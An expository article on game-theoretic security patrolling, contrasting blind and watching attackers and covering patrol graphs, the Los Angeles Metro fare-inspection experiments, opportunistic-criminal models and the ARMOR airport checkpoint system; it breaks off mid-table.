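# Static and Adaptive Attackers in Pursuit-Evasion and Security Games: What Changes When the Attacker Can See the Defender

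## What the attacker knows and when he decides

Pursuit-evasion games and security games are game-theoretic models of conflict between one side that guards, searches or chases and another that attacks, hides or flees. Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni (2012), in *Patrolling security games*, classify many of these games by who moves. In a search game the pursuer moves and the evader stays put, in an ambush game the evader moves and the pursuer waits, and in an infiltration game both move. Security games add targets of unequal value and a defender with too few guards to cover them all. Yang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Patrol Security Game*, list airport checkpoints, American air marshals, Coast Guard patrols and wildlife rangers among the applications.

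In the 1970s, before game theory was applied to patrols, operations researchers worked out how to divide police patrols among districts, treating the crime rate in each district as known and constant. Lin, Atkinson and Glazebrook (2014), in *Optimal Patrol to Uncover Threats in Time When Detection Is Imperfect*, note that most of this earlier work does not account for an adversary who changes his behaviour when patrols appear. Game models do, but many only partly. In those models, the attacker studies the defender beforehand, picks his best plan and carries it out whatever he sees on the day, while the defender may keep reacting to events. How much this simplification matters depends on what the attacker could have seen and how late he could still have changed his plan.

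### Players, states and strategies

Suppose a guard, the defender, protects a museum from a thief, the attacker. The state is the set of facts about the defender that change during play, which here is the room she is in. A strategy is the rule by which a player chooses actions. The guard might walk the rooms in a fixed order, or she might use a randomised strategy and toss a coin at each junction. The thief may know her strategy from a bribed colleague without knowing which room she is in. He may also see which room she is in through a window without knowing her strategy.

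Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, and expected utility is the average utility over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest expected utility against a given strategy of the other. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so the attacker's best response is also the worst one for the defender. Her strategy's guarantee is her expected utility in that worst case.

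In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender commits to a strategy first, and the attacker, who knows that strategy, plays a best response. If her strategy is randomised, she commits to the probabilities. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) points out that this differs from drawing an action at random and letting the other player see the draw. In a two-player zero-sum game, the defender should commit to the strategy that guarantees her the highest expected payoff.

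### Random, committed and adaptive attackers

A random attacker ignores the defender, and his target and time come from a fixed probability distribution. In *A Graph Patrol Problem with Random Attack Times*, Lin, Atkinson and colleagues (2013) model a patroller on a network of nodes. In each time unit she stays where she is or moves to a neighbouring node, and at the end of the unit she detects any attack in progress there. The "attack time" in the title is how long an attack takes to complete, not when it begins. Attackers arrive independently at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), so an attack is equally likely to begin at any moment, and past attacks don't help predict the next one. The patroller knows the probability that an attacker will choose each node. Since nobody reacts to her, she faces a planning problem with a single decision-maker (a Markov decision process), and repeating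 a single route forever is an optimal solution.

One of their examples has two nodes. An attack takes 2 time units on node 1 and 2.5 on node 2, and nine attackers in ten choose node 2. A patroller who alternates between the nodes detects every attack. But one of the rules of thumb that Lin and colleagues examine produces the repeating route 1-1-2. On that route she detects every attack on node 1 but inspects node 2 only every three units. An attack on node 2 succeeds if it begins in the half unit after an inspection, which is one sixth of the time. A random attacker therefore succeeds with probability 0.9 × 1/6 = 0.15.

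Other attackers would do better against the same route. A committed attacker picks the best plan against the defender's strategy before play begins and keeps to it. He always attacks node 2, the only node worth attacking, but he does not know where the patroller is in her cycle, so he succeeds with probability 1/6, hardly more than the random attacker. An adaptive attacker chooses or changes his actions during play based on what he observes. He waits beside node 2 until the patroller has inspected it, then attacks at once and finishes half a unit before she returns, so he always succeeds.

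Lin and colleagues solve their problem for random attackers and for what they call strategic attackers, who choose the node but never see the patroller. These are committed attackers, and the patroller generally has to mix several routes at random against them. The paper suggests future research on an attacker who sees her at his node and strikes as soon as she leaves, but does not solve that case.

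Random and committed attackers are both static because their plans do not change during play, but they call for different defences. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) studies how to divide a limited resource among sites. The best policy against chance is to concentrate the resource on priority sites, but it is better to spread it out against a strategic opponent, because he will look for sites the defender has neglected. Committed attackers are still common in current work. *Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment* (Mellor, Glazebrook and colleagues, 2026) allows for an adversary who knows the patrol policy but assumes he never knows where the patroller is.

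The attacker in Basilico and colleagues' model is adaptive. He can wait outside and watch indefinitely, and his plans have the form "wait until the patroller has just walked this stretch, then enter that target". Even if he writes such a plan a year ahead, it is adaptive because what he does on the day depends on what he sees.

Yang and colleagues distinguish three degrees of observation, and in all three the attacker knows the defender's strategy. With full visibility, he learns the patroller's position whenever she arrives at a site. With local visibility, he chooses a site first and strikes just after she leaves it, so he can adapt his timing but not his target. With no visibility, he learns nothing about her position. The quantity the defender should minimise depends on what the attacker can see. If capture ends the attack but carries no further penalty, and each target yields a constant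 amount per time slot, then under full visibility his payoff is the target's yield multiplied by the expected time the patroller needs to reach it. He therefore strikes when she is where she would take longest, on average, to reach the target. Under local visibility, his payoff depends instead on how long she takes to return.

The attacker may also see one part of the state and have to guess another. *Energy as a Concealable State* (Mareddy, 2026) describes a patrolling drone whose position the attacker can see but whose battery level he cannot. A drone that drifts towards its base is probably low on charge, so an attacker who remembers its earlier positions can infer when the targets are about to be unguarded.

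Information helps an attacker only if he gets it before he decides. A thief who has a camera on the guard but must fix the hour of the burglary a month ahead is no better off for that burglary than a blind attacker. Here, "blind" and "watching" refer only to whether the attacker observes the state. A blind attacker observes none of it, though he may know the defender's strategy perfectly, and a watching attacker observes all or part of it.

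Adapting during one attack is also different from learning over many. In repeated-game theory, "adaptive" usually has the second meaning. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) contrasts an oblivious adversary, whose behaviour is effectively fixed before the game starts, like the weather, with an adaptive one, who reacts to the player's past actions. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), the adversary's policy in each episode is a fixed function of the learner's last few policies. A burglar like this might change his habits from month to month as he studies the patrols, but on any given night still follow a plan he made at home.

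An attacker can also benefit from repetition without seeing anything during an attack. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) gives a sequence of attacks that misleads a defender who always plays the strategy that would have been best against the attack frequencies so far. She repeatedly picks the wrong strategy, and her shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

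### Why a free look cannot hurt the attacker

Fix the defender's strategy, and suppose that the attacker knows it and can observe something about the state at no cost. Write U(a, x) for his utility from attack a when the state is x, E for an average over the defender's randomisation, and y for what he observes. Let b be the attack he would choose blind. Then:

1. After every observation y, the largest value of E[U(a, x) given y] over all attacks a is at least E[U(b, x) given y], because b is one of the attacks on offer.
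2. Averaged over y, the left side is what he earns by watching and the right side is E[U(b, x)], what he earns blind.

So watching never lowers the attacker's expected utility, because he can always ignore what he saw. It adds nothing exactly when b is still a best attack after everything he might see. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, start from the same observation and recall a sharper result that David Blackwell published in 1953. For finite problems, one source of information is at least as good as another in every single-person decision exactly when adding noise to the first could produce the second. For example, a sharp camera is at least as useful to the attacker as a blurred camera with the same view, whatever his goals.

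Sometimes an attacker gains nothing by watching the defender. Mellor and colleagues ask how a patroller should divide her search effort among several locations when travel between them takes no time. The best policy gives each location a constant share, inversely proportional to how fast she detects attackers there. If she detects attackers at a rate of one per hour at the first location and two per hour at the second, she gives them two thirds and one third of her effort, and the expected time to detection is an hour and a half at either. This division never changes, so an attacker who watched her would learn nothing he could use. When travel takes time, she is always either travelling or at a single location, so an attacker can observe where she is.

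In a zero-sum game, the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. Whatever strategy she chooses, she can guarantee herself no more against an attacker who observes her than against one who doesn't. Her best guarantee can't be higher either, so being observed hurts her or makes no difference. In *Leveraging Noisy Observations in Zero-Sum Games*, Athanasakos and Perlaza (2024) studied an intermediate case, where one player commits to probabilities and the other gets a noisy signal of the action she actually took. They proved that the observer's equilibrium payoff lies between what he would get with no signal and with a perfect one.

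Outside zero-sum games the second half of the argument fails, because an attack that is better for the attacker need not be worse for the defender. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) stresses that security games are generally not zero-sum. A small game from Conitzer has this structure. Player 1 chooses a row, player 2 chooses a column, and each cell lists player 1's utility, then player 2's.

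| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If neither player sees the other's choice, player 1 plays Up, which is better for her in both columns. Player 2 expects this and plays Left, and she gets 1. If he sees her action before he moves, she plays Down, he answers Right, and she gets 2, so she gains by being observed. She does better still if he knows her probabilities but not the action drawn. When she commits to Up and Down with probability one half each, Left and Right are equally good for him, and she averages 2.5 if he plays Right. If he also sees the action drawn, he answers Up with Left and Down with Right, and her average from that strategy falls to 1.5. Games in which a defender profits by deliberately sending signals also depend on the possibility of gaining by being observed.

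More information can even hurt the people who receive it. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel repeat an example in which two players guess the colour of a card, one after the other. If both guess the same colour, each gets $2. If they differ, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the colour, the second player always contradicts the first, and each gets $3 on average. When both know it, both say it and each gets $2. The proof above still holds, because a player who knows the colour could do as well as before if the other player played as before. But the other player also knows the colour, so she plays differently.

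### One guard, two doors

One guard protects two doors, and an attack takes one period. The guard chooses her first door by tossing a coin. In every later period she stays at her current door with probability s and switches with probability 1 − s. The attacker strikes one door, and the guard catches him if she is at that door in the next period. A capture is worth 1 to the guard and −1 to the attacker, and an escape is worth 0 to both, so the guard's expected utility is the probability of capture.

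A blind attacker knows s but not where she is. By symmetry she is equally likely to be at either door in any period, so she catches him with probability 1/2 whatever s is. A watching attacker sees her present door. She catches him with probability s if he strikes there and 1 − s if he strikes the other door. He picks the door with the lower probability, so she catches him with probability min(s, 1 − s). That is 1/2 at s = 0.5, where her present door doesn't affect her next one, and 0.1 at s = 0.9.

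The intruder needs to know s, at least roughly. At s = 0.1 the guard switches doors nine times in ten, so an intruder who sees her at the left door and tries the right one, expecting her to stay, will usually meet her there. Seeing the guard helps him only if he also has a correct idea of her strategy, which is why the proof assumed that he does.

If the defender can switch doors as often as she likes, she picks s = 0.5 and loses nothing by being observed. If she can switch in at most a fifth of periods, because the walk between the doors is long or tiring, then s is at least 0.8 and the best she can guarantee against a watching attacker is 0.2. Varying the probability of a switch from period to period would not help her, because it would still have to be 0.2 or lower in some periods, and a patient attacker who knew her rule and had followed her movements would wait for one of those.

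A defender who expects a blind attacker has no reason to prefer one permitted value of s over another, because all of them work equally well against him. She might choose s = 0.9 to move less.

| Strategy | Meets a blind attacker | Meets a watching attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared for a blind attacker (s = 0.9) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Prepared for a watching attacker (s = 0.8) | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Three differences between these numbers measure three kinds of loss. The loss from being observed is the best the defender can guarantee against a blind attacker minus the best she can guarantee against a watching one, here 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. No choice of strategy avoids this loss. The loss from ignoring observation is the best guarantee against a watching attacker minus what the strategy prepared for a blind attacker earns against a watching one, here 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. She incurs it when she wrongly assumes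 the attacker is blind. The loss from needless caution comes from the opposite mistake. It is the best guarantee against a blind attacker minus what the strategy prepared for a watching attacker earns against a blind one, here 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

The sizes of these losses depend heavily on the constraint. For a guard who can switch freely, the loss from being observed is 0, but if she has settled on s = 0.9, the loss from ignoring observation is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. That loss depends partly on how she happened to break a tie, and it would have been 0 if she had happened to pick s = 0.5.

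Preparing for a watching attacker lowers the defender's payoff against a blind one if switching doors carries a penalty. If she can switch as often as she likes but loses 0.1 for a switch in the period of the attack, her best strategy against a blind attacker is never to switch, which earns her 0.5. The same strategy earns her 0 against a watching attacker, who attacks the other door. If she prepares for a watching attacker, she still chooses s = 0.5 and earns 0.45 against either attacker, because she incurs the penalty half the time. The loss from being observed is 0.05, the loss from ignoring observation is 0.45, and the loss from needless caution is 0.05.

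In a zero-sum game, none of the three losses can be negative, and the loss from needless caution can never exceed the loss from being observed. A blind attacker has fewer ways to exploit the defender, so the strategy prepared for a watching attacker earns at least as much against a blind one. Its shortfall from 0.5 in these examples is therefore at most the gap between the two best guarantees. The loss from ignoring observation can exceed that gap, and in the last example it is nine times as large as the other two.

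## Train patrols in Los Angeles: the defender adapts and the attacker does not

The Los Angeles Metro Rail system has no ticket barriers, so officers of the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department check tickets on trains and in stations. About 300,000 people ride each day, and consultants estimated in 2007 that fare evasion cost the system $5.6 million a year. *TRUSTS* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) presents a computer program for scheduling these patrols. Each day the program draws a patrol for each team at random, using probabilities it computed in advance.

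The attackers in this game are fare evaders. Yin and colleagues assume that each rider takes the same train every day, learns from experience how often officers check it, and decides before the trip whether to buy a ticket. The ticket costs $1.50 and the fine in the model is $100, so a rider gains by evading when his chance of a check is below 1.5%. He is a committed attacker because he knows the officers' strategy but does not react to where they are on a given day.

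The schedules failed because the defender could not keep to them. Each one was a list of places and times, and interruptions disrupted four of the five that the department tried. An officer who stopped to write a citation missed her next train and could not reach the remaining places on her list in time. Often the team abandoned the whole schedule.

*Game-theoretic Randomization for Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Jiang, Yin and colleagues, 2013) replaced the list with a policy, which gives an instruction for every place and time at which an officer might be. *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) developed the method further and tried it on real trains. An officer who misses a train looks up her new place and time on a smartphone and continues from there.

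These policies come from a Markov decision process in which delays and emergencies are chance events, and the defender adapts only to these events. Both papers describe the model as a special case of a stochastic Stackelberg game, in which play moves from state to state and the follower normally acts in each one. Here the follower picks one action in the initial state and keeps to it. A rider, for example, decides whether to buy a ticket and does not change his mind if he then sees two officers on the platform.

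### From a timetable to a linear program

Delle Fave and colleagues explain the method with a small example. One officer guards two locations, L1 and L2, at times 0, 1 and 2. At times 0 and 1 she can stay where she is, which always works, or try to go to the other location, which works with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves her where she was. The attacker picks one location and either time 1 or time 2. If she is there at that time, both players get 0. Otherwise he gets 1 and she gets −1.

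A state is a place and a time, so this example has six states. Time only runs forward, so the officer never visits the same state twice. A transition consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. Each of the four states at times 0 and 1 has three transitions (stay, move and succeed, move and fail), which makes 12. A trajectory is a complete path through the day, and there are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 of them. The method works because it needs only the transitions. With ten steps instead of two, there would be 60 transitions and 118,098 trajectories.

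Write T(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The unknowns are also probabilities. Let w(s, a) be the probability that the officer reaches state s and takes action a there, and let x(s, a, s′) be the probability that she does so and ends up in s′. Whatever her policy, these numbers obey the following flow constraints:

1. x(s, a, s′) = w(s, a) × T(s, a, s′), because chance decides where an action leads.
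2. At every state, the x-values of the transitions coming in add up to the w-values of the actions going out.
3. The probabilities of all possible starting states add up to 1.
4. No w-value is negative.

Suppose the officer starts at L1 or L2 with probability 0.5 each and always tries to move. She starts at L1 and reaches L2 with probability 0.45, and she starts at L2 and fails to leave with probability 0.05, so she is at L2 at time 1 with probability 0.5.

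The players' payoffs can be written in terms of x if utilities are separable, which means that the payoff from a whole trajectory is the sum of amounts attached to its individual transitions. In the example, the attacker gets 1 for a transition that ends at the time of his attack but in the other location, and 0 for every other transition. (The amounts printed in the two papers do not add up to the right totals, but the method does not depend on them.) Against any fixed attack, the officer's expected utility is then a sum of x-values, each multiplied by a known amount.

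If the game is zero-sum, the defender can find her best strategy by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the goal and all the constraints are linear in the unknowns. Standard software solves very large ones. The program maximises a number u, subject to the flow constraints and the requirement that u not exceed her expected utility against any possible attack. With several types of attacker, there is one u for each type, and the program maximises their average, weighted by how common the types are. The program remains valid if the defender also earns rewards that have nothing to do with the attacker, such as credit for helping a lost child.

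The solution is a table of probabilities, which must be converted into instructions for the officer. In state s, she takes action a with probability w(s, a) divided by the sum of the w-values of all actions in s. Delle Fave and colleagues prove that this policy reproduces every x-value in the solution. The policy depends only on her current place and time, so she does not need to remember how she got there.

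Fare inspection does not quite fit the model because a rider inspected twice on one trip pays only one fine, so his payoff is not a sum over transitions. The program counts both fines, so its answer is an upper bound on revenue. In simulations that charged only one fine per trip, the resulting policies always earned more than 99% of that bound, so double checks must have been rare.

Separable utilities also mean that patrol teams do not have to coordinate. Without separable utilities, one team's best action may depend on whether another is held up by an emergency. A single model then has to track all the teams together, and its size grows exponentially with the number of teams.

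### What breaks when the attacker watches

Suppose the attacker in the example sees where the officer is at time 1 and then chooses where to strike at time 2. He can now choose a different attack for each observation, so the program needs a constraint for each pair of observation and attack. The program stays linear in this case because the x-values already include the probability that she is at L1 at time 1 and at L2 at time 2.

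If the attack comes two or more steps after the observation, the program stops being linear. The chance that the defender is at L1 at time 1 and at L2 at time 3 depends on her move at time 2. The probability of that move is a ratio of unknowns, and the calculation multiplies it by another unknown. Giving every history its own unknown would make the program linear again, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the patrol's length.

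In *Minimizing Expected Intrusion Detection Time in Adversarial Patrolling* (2022), the attacker can also wait. His strategy specifies, for each history of the defender's moves, whether to attack a particular target or wait. At every moment he compares the payoff from attacking now with the payoff he could expect later, given what he has seen. The Los Angeles program controls only coverage probabilities, meaning the chance that a place is guarded at a given time, taken over all of the defender's randomisation. A waiting attacker cares about that chance given the defender's current position.

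Two very different policies can therefore have the same value in the program. If the officer tosses a coin for her starting location and then never moves, each location has a coverage probability of 0.5 at both times, as it does when she always tries to move. Both policies satisfy every constraint with u = −0.5. No policy does better, because the two coverage probabilities at any time add up to 1 and the attacker can pick the location with the lower one.

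An attacker who watches her can immediately tell these policies apart. If she never moves, he attacks the other location and always succeeds. If she always tries to move, he attacks her current location and succeeds with probability 0.9. She can protect herself by trying to move with probability 5/9. She then moves with probability 5/9 × 0.9 = 0.5, so her next location is independent of her current one.

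| Strategy | Meets a blind attacker | Meets a watching attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared for a blind attacker: never moves | −0.5 | −1 |
| Prepared for a blind attacker: always tries to move | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Prepared for a watching attacker: tries to move with probability 5/9 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The losses from being observed and from needless caution are both 0. The loss from ignoring observation is 0.5 or 0.4, depending on which solution the software returns. These results depend on how freely the defender can move, as they did for the guard with two doors. If her attempts to move succeeded only three times in ten, she could guarantee no more than −0.7 against a watching attacker, and the loss from being observed would be 0.2.

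### Is it reasonable to fix the attacker?

Jiang and colleagues give the size of the problem as one reason for keeping the attacker fixed. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* gives a general method for attackers who can act in every state, but Jiang and colleagues point out that it does not handle several types of attacker or scale to the number of states in the Los Angeles system. The Blue Line alone has 22 stations, 287 trains a day and 46,630 types of rider, each defined by an origin, destination and departure time. With a fixed attacker, the researchers solved every case they timed within an hour, using three patrol teams on three-hour shifts. The size of the problem is a good reason not to model riders who track the patrol all day, but a weaker reason to ignore a rider who glances along the platform, because an approximate model could include that much.

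They also cite *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* (Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, 2012), which showed that finding the leader's best strategy in the general game is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. This holds if the leader can use only the present state or a fixed amount of recent history, and also if she remembers everything but cannot send the follower signals.

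However, the games in these proofs are not zero-sum. In one, each knapsack item becomes a deal that benefits the leader but hurts the follower, and the leader must choose the best set of deals without making the follower quit. The fare game has no such deals, because the railway loses whatever a rider saves. The proofs therefore don't settle whether a fare game is hard or easy to solve when riders can watch the patrols.

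A third argument is that fare evaders plan ahead. Yin and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 82% of riders used the system at least three days a week, so most riders could learn the odds of being checked and decide at home whether to pay. This argument fits a commuter who makes that decision once a month. But a rider can also plan to buy a ticket only when he sees a uniformed officer near the ticket machine, which is an adaptive plan.

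Such a plan could save a rider nearly the whole fare. If officers check a train on 1.5% of days, a rider who can't tell which days those are pays $1.50 per trip on average, whether he buys a ticket or evades the fare. A rider who could tell before he reached the ticket machine would buy only on those days and pay about two cents per trip on average. If the department could not check that train more often, being observed would lose it about $1.48 per trip.

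Correa, Harks and colleagues (2014), in *Fare Evasion in Transit Networks*, studied a weaker form of adaptation. Riders in their model choose a route to avoid inspections, and the fine includes a ticket for the rest of the trip. A non-adaptive rider stays on his route after paying a fine, while an adaptive rider switches to the quickest one. In their example, the fine is $2 and officers check the first leg half the time. For the second leg, the rider can take a quick train that officers always check, or a slow one that they never check but that takes time he values at $1.

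Without adapting, the rider expects to pay $2 on either route. On the slow route, for example, he pays $1 in time and an average of $1 in fines. If he adapts, he plans to take the slow train but switches to the quick one after a fine, so he pays $2 or $1 with equal probability, or $1.50 on average. Correa and colleagues prove that the best fixed plan never costs more than 4/3 as much as the best adaptive one, which is the ratio in this example. But these riders learn about an inspection only when it happens to them, so the bound does not cover a rider who sees officers ahead and gets off the train.

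The last argument, that riders can't see the patrol, is true of most of the network, since a rider at one station does not know who is checking tickets six stops away. But riders can see nearby officers, because the officers wear uniforms. In *The Uniformed Patroller Game* (2019), the attacker sees the patroller only when she is at his location. He can still time his attack by waiting until she has been gone for a chosen number of periods.

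### Simulations and three weeks on the Blue Line

Delle Fave and colleagues first tested their policies in simulations based on real timetables and passenger counts. The simulated riders knew how often officers would check them on average, based on 100,000 simulated patrols, and chose their best response. The simulations tested how well each patrol coped with interruptions, but every rider was a committed attacker who did not adapt during a patrol.

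The researchers compared their policy with TRUSTS schedules that used one of two simple rules after an interruption. A team either abandoned its schedule and returned to base, or chose its next actions at random. On the Red Line, with six teams, three-hour shifts and ten-minute delays, raising the chance of a delay in each operation from 0 to 25% cut revenue by 75.4% for teams that returned to base, 37.0% for teams that acted at random, and 3.6% for teams that followed the new policy.

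Evasion was even more sensitive to delays. With no delays, 11.2% of riders did better by not buying a ticket. With a 5% chance of delay, that share rose to 74.3% if teams gave up and 43.9% if they improvised, but barely changed under the new policy. Small changes in coverage can have large effects because every rider in the model stops buying tickets once the risk falls below 1.5%.

The field experiment ran on the Blue Line on 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Each day a team of two officers patrolled for up to two hours. They followed the game-theoretic policy on 11 days, for 855 minutes in total, and a policy that chose among the available actions with equal probability on the other 10 days, for 765 minutes. The department had asked the researchers not to test fixed schedules again because it could not accept failures in real service. Nobody told the officers which kind of schedule they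 had.

The researchers did not know how likely delays were or how long they would last. They generated many versions of the model, each with five possible delay lengths of up to 30 minutes, solved all of them, and deployed the policy with the best worst-case performance.

| Average per 30 minutes | Game-theoretic policy | Random policy |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Fare evaders caught | 15.52 | 9.55 |
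| Warnings | 10.42 | 6.48 |
| Violations | 5.03 | 3.07 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Officers could ask for a new schedule if they were delayed or thought their instructions were a waste of time. Delays, which averaged 12 minutes, led to 18 requests under the game-theoretic policy and 16 under the random one. Officers rejected their instructions on 8 of the 10 days under the random policy and never under the game-theoretic one. The game-theoretic policy therefore beat a random policy that officers were correcting with their own judgement.

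Most of the game-theoretic policy's advantage over the random one came from checking more people. Officers caught 16.0% of the passengers they checked under the game-theoretic policy and 15.7% under the random one, so it sent them to busier places but not to places with a noticeably higher evasion rate. Delle Fave and colleagues ask whether officers posted permanently at the most crowded stations would have done as well. They did not have time to test this, but they expect passengers would eventually learn to avoid such officers.

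The experiment was too short to show how riders respond. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that riders had little chance to learn the patrol probabilities, because one team was on the line for at most two hours a day. They describe the experiment as a test of a strategy whose guarantee does not depend on what riders know about those probabilities. That guarantee still assumes that riders cannot react to where officers are on the day. The researchers propose a year-long trial, which might show whether riders learn the probabilities. Detecting whether riders react to seeing officers would require records of ticket purchases shortly before and after officers appeared.

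### Criminals who react to the officers they see

Several of the same researchers soon dropped the assumption of a fixed attacker. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2014), in *Defending Against Opportunistic Criminals*, argue that most urban criminals plan little and react to what they find. In their example, a thief in a metro system like the one in Los Angeles moves from station to station, looks for an opportunity at each, and may steal several times before he leaves. If he sees an officer at his station, he does not steal there and chooses where to go next.

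He makes that choice in three steps:

1. He estimates where the officer is. If he sees her, he knows. If not, he takes the share of time she spends at each place in the long run, rules out his own station, and scales up the rest. If she spends 20% of her time at his station and 30% at the next one, he puts the chance that she is at the next one at 0.3/0.8 = 37.5%.
2. He works out how likely she is to be at each station by the time he could get there. The value of a station to him is the chance that she will be absent, multiplied by how attractive the station is to thieves and divided by the travel time.
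3. He picks a station at random, with probability proportional to its value raised to the power λ. The number λ measures how rational he is. At λ = 0 all stations are equally likely, and at high λ he almost always goes to the one with the highest value.

The model also lets him misjudge the officer's strategy, by assuming that her choices are closer to uniformly random than they really are.

If λ = 0, the thief is a random attacker who ignores the patrol, and the officer's best strategy is to stay at the most attractive station. At higher values of λ, a thief who knows the officer's strategy can learn to go elsewhere, so the officer has a reason to move.

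To find a good patrol, Zhang and colleagues track the thief's station and the officer's location together. With three stations connected by trains in both directions, the thief has three possible locations and the officer has nine (three stations and six trains), so there are 27 combinations. This number grows exponentially with the number of officers, so they also developed an approximation that tracks only the thief's station and whether he can see an officer there. With three stations, that leaves six combinations, however many officers there are. On a network with six stations and one officer, the exact method took about 50 minutes to beat the approximation, and then did less than 1% better.

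The experiments used simplified networks of 6, 10 and 20 stations, with each station's attractiveness drawn at random. Zhang and colleagues compared their patrol with a uniformly random one and with the best patrol against a strategic attacker who strikes a single target. Their patrol led to significantly less crime at every level of rationality they tested. It kept its advantage when they designed it for λ = 1 but the thieves had a different λ. *Keeping Pace with Criminals* (2016) continued this work on criminals who adapt to patrols.

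This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of observation, because the opportunistic thief, unlike the strategic attacker, also strikes repeatedly, chooses partly at random and prefers nearby targets. In a separate test that comes closer, Zhang and colleagues let the thieves know exactly where all the officers were, instead of seeing only their own station, and the patrol's performance fell by less than 6%.

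The fall is probably small because these thieves choose partly at random and officers may have moved by the time a thief arrives. A patient attacker who was already at his target would gain more from knowing where the officers were. The test also includes no thieves who cannot see officers at all, so the 6% measures only the defender's loss when a thief sees the whole network instead of one station, not the full loss from being observed.

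## Airport checkpoints: does the attacker know the probabilities?

Since 2007, a program called ARMOR has chosen at random where police put checkpoints on the roads into Los Angeles International Airport and which terminals they patrol with bomb-sniffing dogs. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes the game ARMOR solves. The model assumes that the attacker has studied police habits beforehand, so he knows the probabilities but not where the checkpoints will be. Unlike a thief on the metro, who learns something when he sees an officer, he sees nothing useful on the day. He is therefore a committed attacker and blind to the state. A real attacker may not know even the probabilities.

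### How ARMOR sets checkpoints

*Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues) gives an example with two checkpoints and three roads, A, B and C, where C matters much less than the others. The program might choose A and B with probability 70%, A and C with probability 15%, and B and C with probability 15%. The coverage probability is then 85% for A, 85% for B and 30% for C. An attacker who has watched for a year may know all these probabilities and still not know which two roads will have checkpoints tomorrow.

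Security experts provided the payoffs, which depend on how likely a checkpoint is to catch an attacker in that road's traffic, how much damage he could do, and what type of attacker he is. The game includes several types, such as well-financed terrorists and amateurs, each with an estimated probability. Each type picks a road or stays away. The game is not zero-sum, because a captured attacker may still value the publicity.

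Before ARMOR, the police rotated the checkpoints with some random changes but never used the same one two days running, so anyone who saw a checkpoint knew that road would be clear the next day. In *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) simulated attackers who watched for up to 100 days and looked for such patterns. With one checkpoint and five roads, the police did better with ARMOR's strategy than with a fixed rotation or a random schedule that never repeated a road two days running.

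Results from the real checkpoints are harder to interpret. Officers found 30 drug offences at checkpoints in 2008, compared with 4 in the 15 months before ARMOR. But Jain and colleagues warn that the number of checkpoints also varied. The figures also do not show what attackers knew.

In *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (2012), An, Kempe and colleagues defend the assumption that the attacker cannot change his plan on the day of the attack. They argue that a serious attack is too complex for him to prepare several versions and pick one at the last minute. This is plausible for a bomb plot that takes months to prepare, but less so for a smuggler who sees a checkpoint ahead and takes another road. The assumption also fails if somebody leaks the day's deployment.

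### Why one strategy can serve both cases

If the attacker cannot learn the probabilities, the two sides in effect move at the same time. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. Because the attacker can't watch the defender, he has to work out her strategy from her payoffs.

The two strategies can differ. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, by Korzhyk, Yin, Kiekintveld, Conitzer and Tambe, uses the earlier game with rows Up and Down. Player 1 earns 2.5 by committing to play each row half the time, and 1 in the Nash equilibrium. If she plays the same mix but player 2 does not know it, he expects Up and answers Left, and she earns 0.5.

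In many security games the defender does not face this dilemma. Suppose the attacker strikes one target, and the payoffs depend only on which target it is and whether it is guarded. Guarding a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. Each guard has a list of schedules, which are sets of targets that she can cover together. Korzhyk and his co-authors prove that if every subset of a feasible schedule is also feasible, every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. The proof runs as follows:

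1. Make the game zero-sum by replacing the defender's payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's. Extra coverage at a target is worth the probability of an attack there, multiplied by the difference that a guard makes. The new payoffs change that difference, but a matching change in the attack probabilities cancels it out. The defender's Nash strategies are therefore the same in both games. In the zero-sum game, they are the strategies that hold the attacker's best payoff to its lowest possible level, E*.
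2. Suppose a Stackelberg strategy leaves the attacker with more than E*, and compare it with a strategy that holds him to E*. The second strategy must put more coverage on every target that he was willing to attack under the first.
3. Starting from the second strategy, reduce coverage on those targets until each gives him slightly more than E*. The subset condition allows the defender to do this without changing her coverage elsewhere.
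4. The attacker's best targets are the same as under the Stackelberg strategy, but the defender now covers all of them better. She earns more than before, so the first strategy was not a Stackelberg strategy after all.

The defender also doesn't need to know which Nash equilibrium the attacker is playing. If there are several, any of her equilibrium strategies combined with any of his is itself an equilibrium.

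An airport checkpoint or dog team covers one place at a time, so the subset condition holds. If the guards are also interchangeable, the defender has only one such strategy, except under certain borderline payoffs.

### Restricted schedules and several attacks

The result can fail without the subset condition. In one counterexample, a single guard can cover T1 and T2 together or T3 and T4 together, but no smaller set.

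| Target | Defender's utility: guarded / unguarded | Attacker's utility: guarded / unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 10 / 9 | 2 / 5 |
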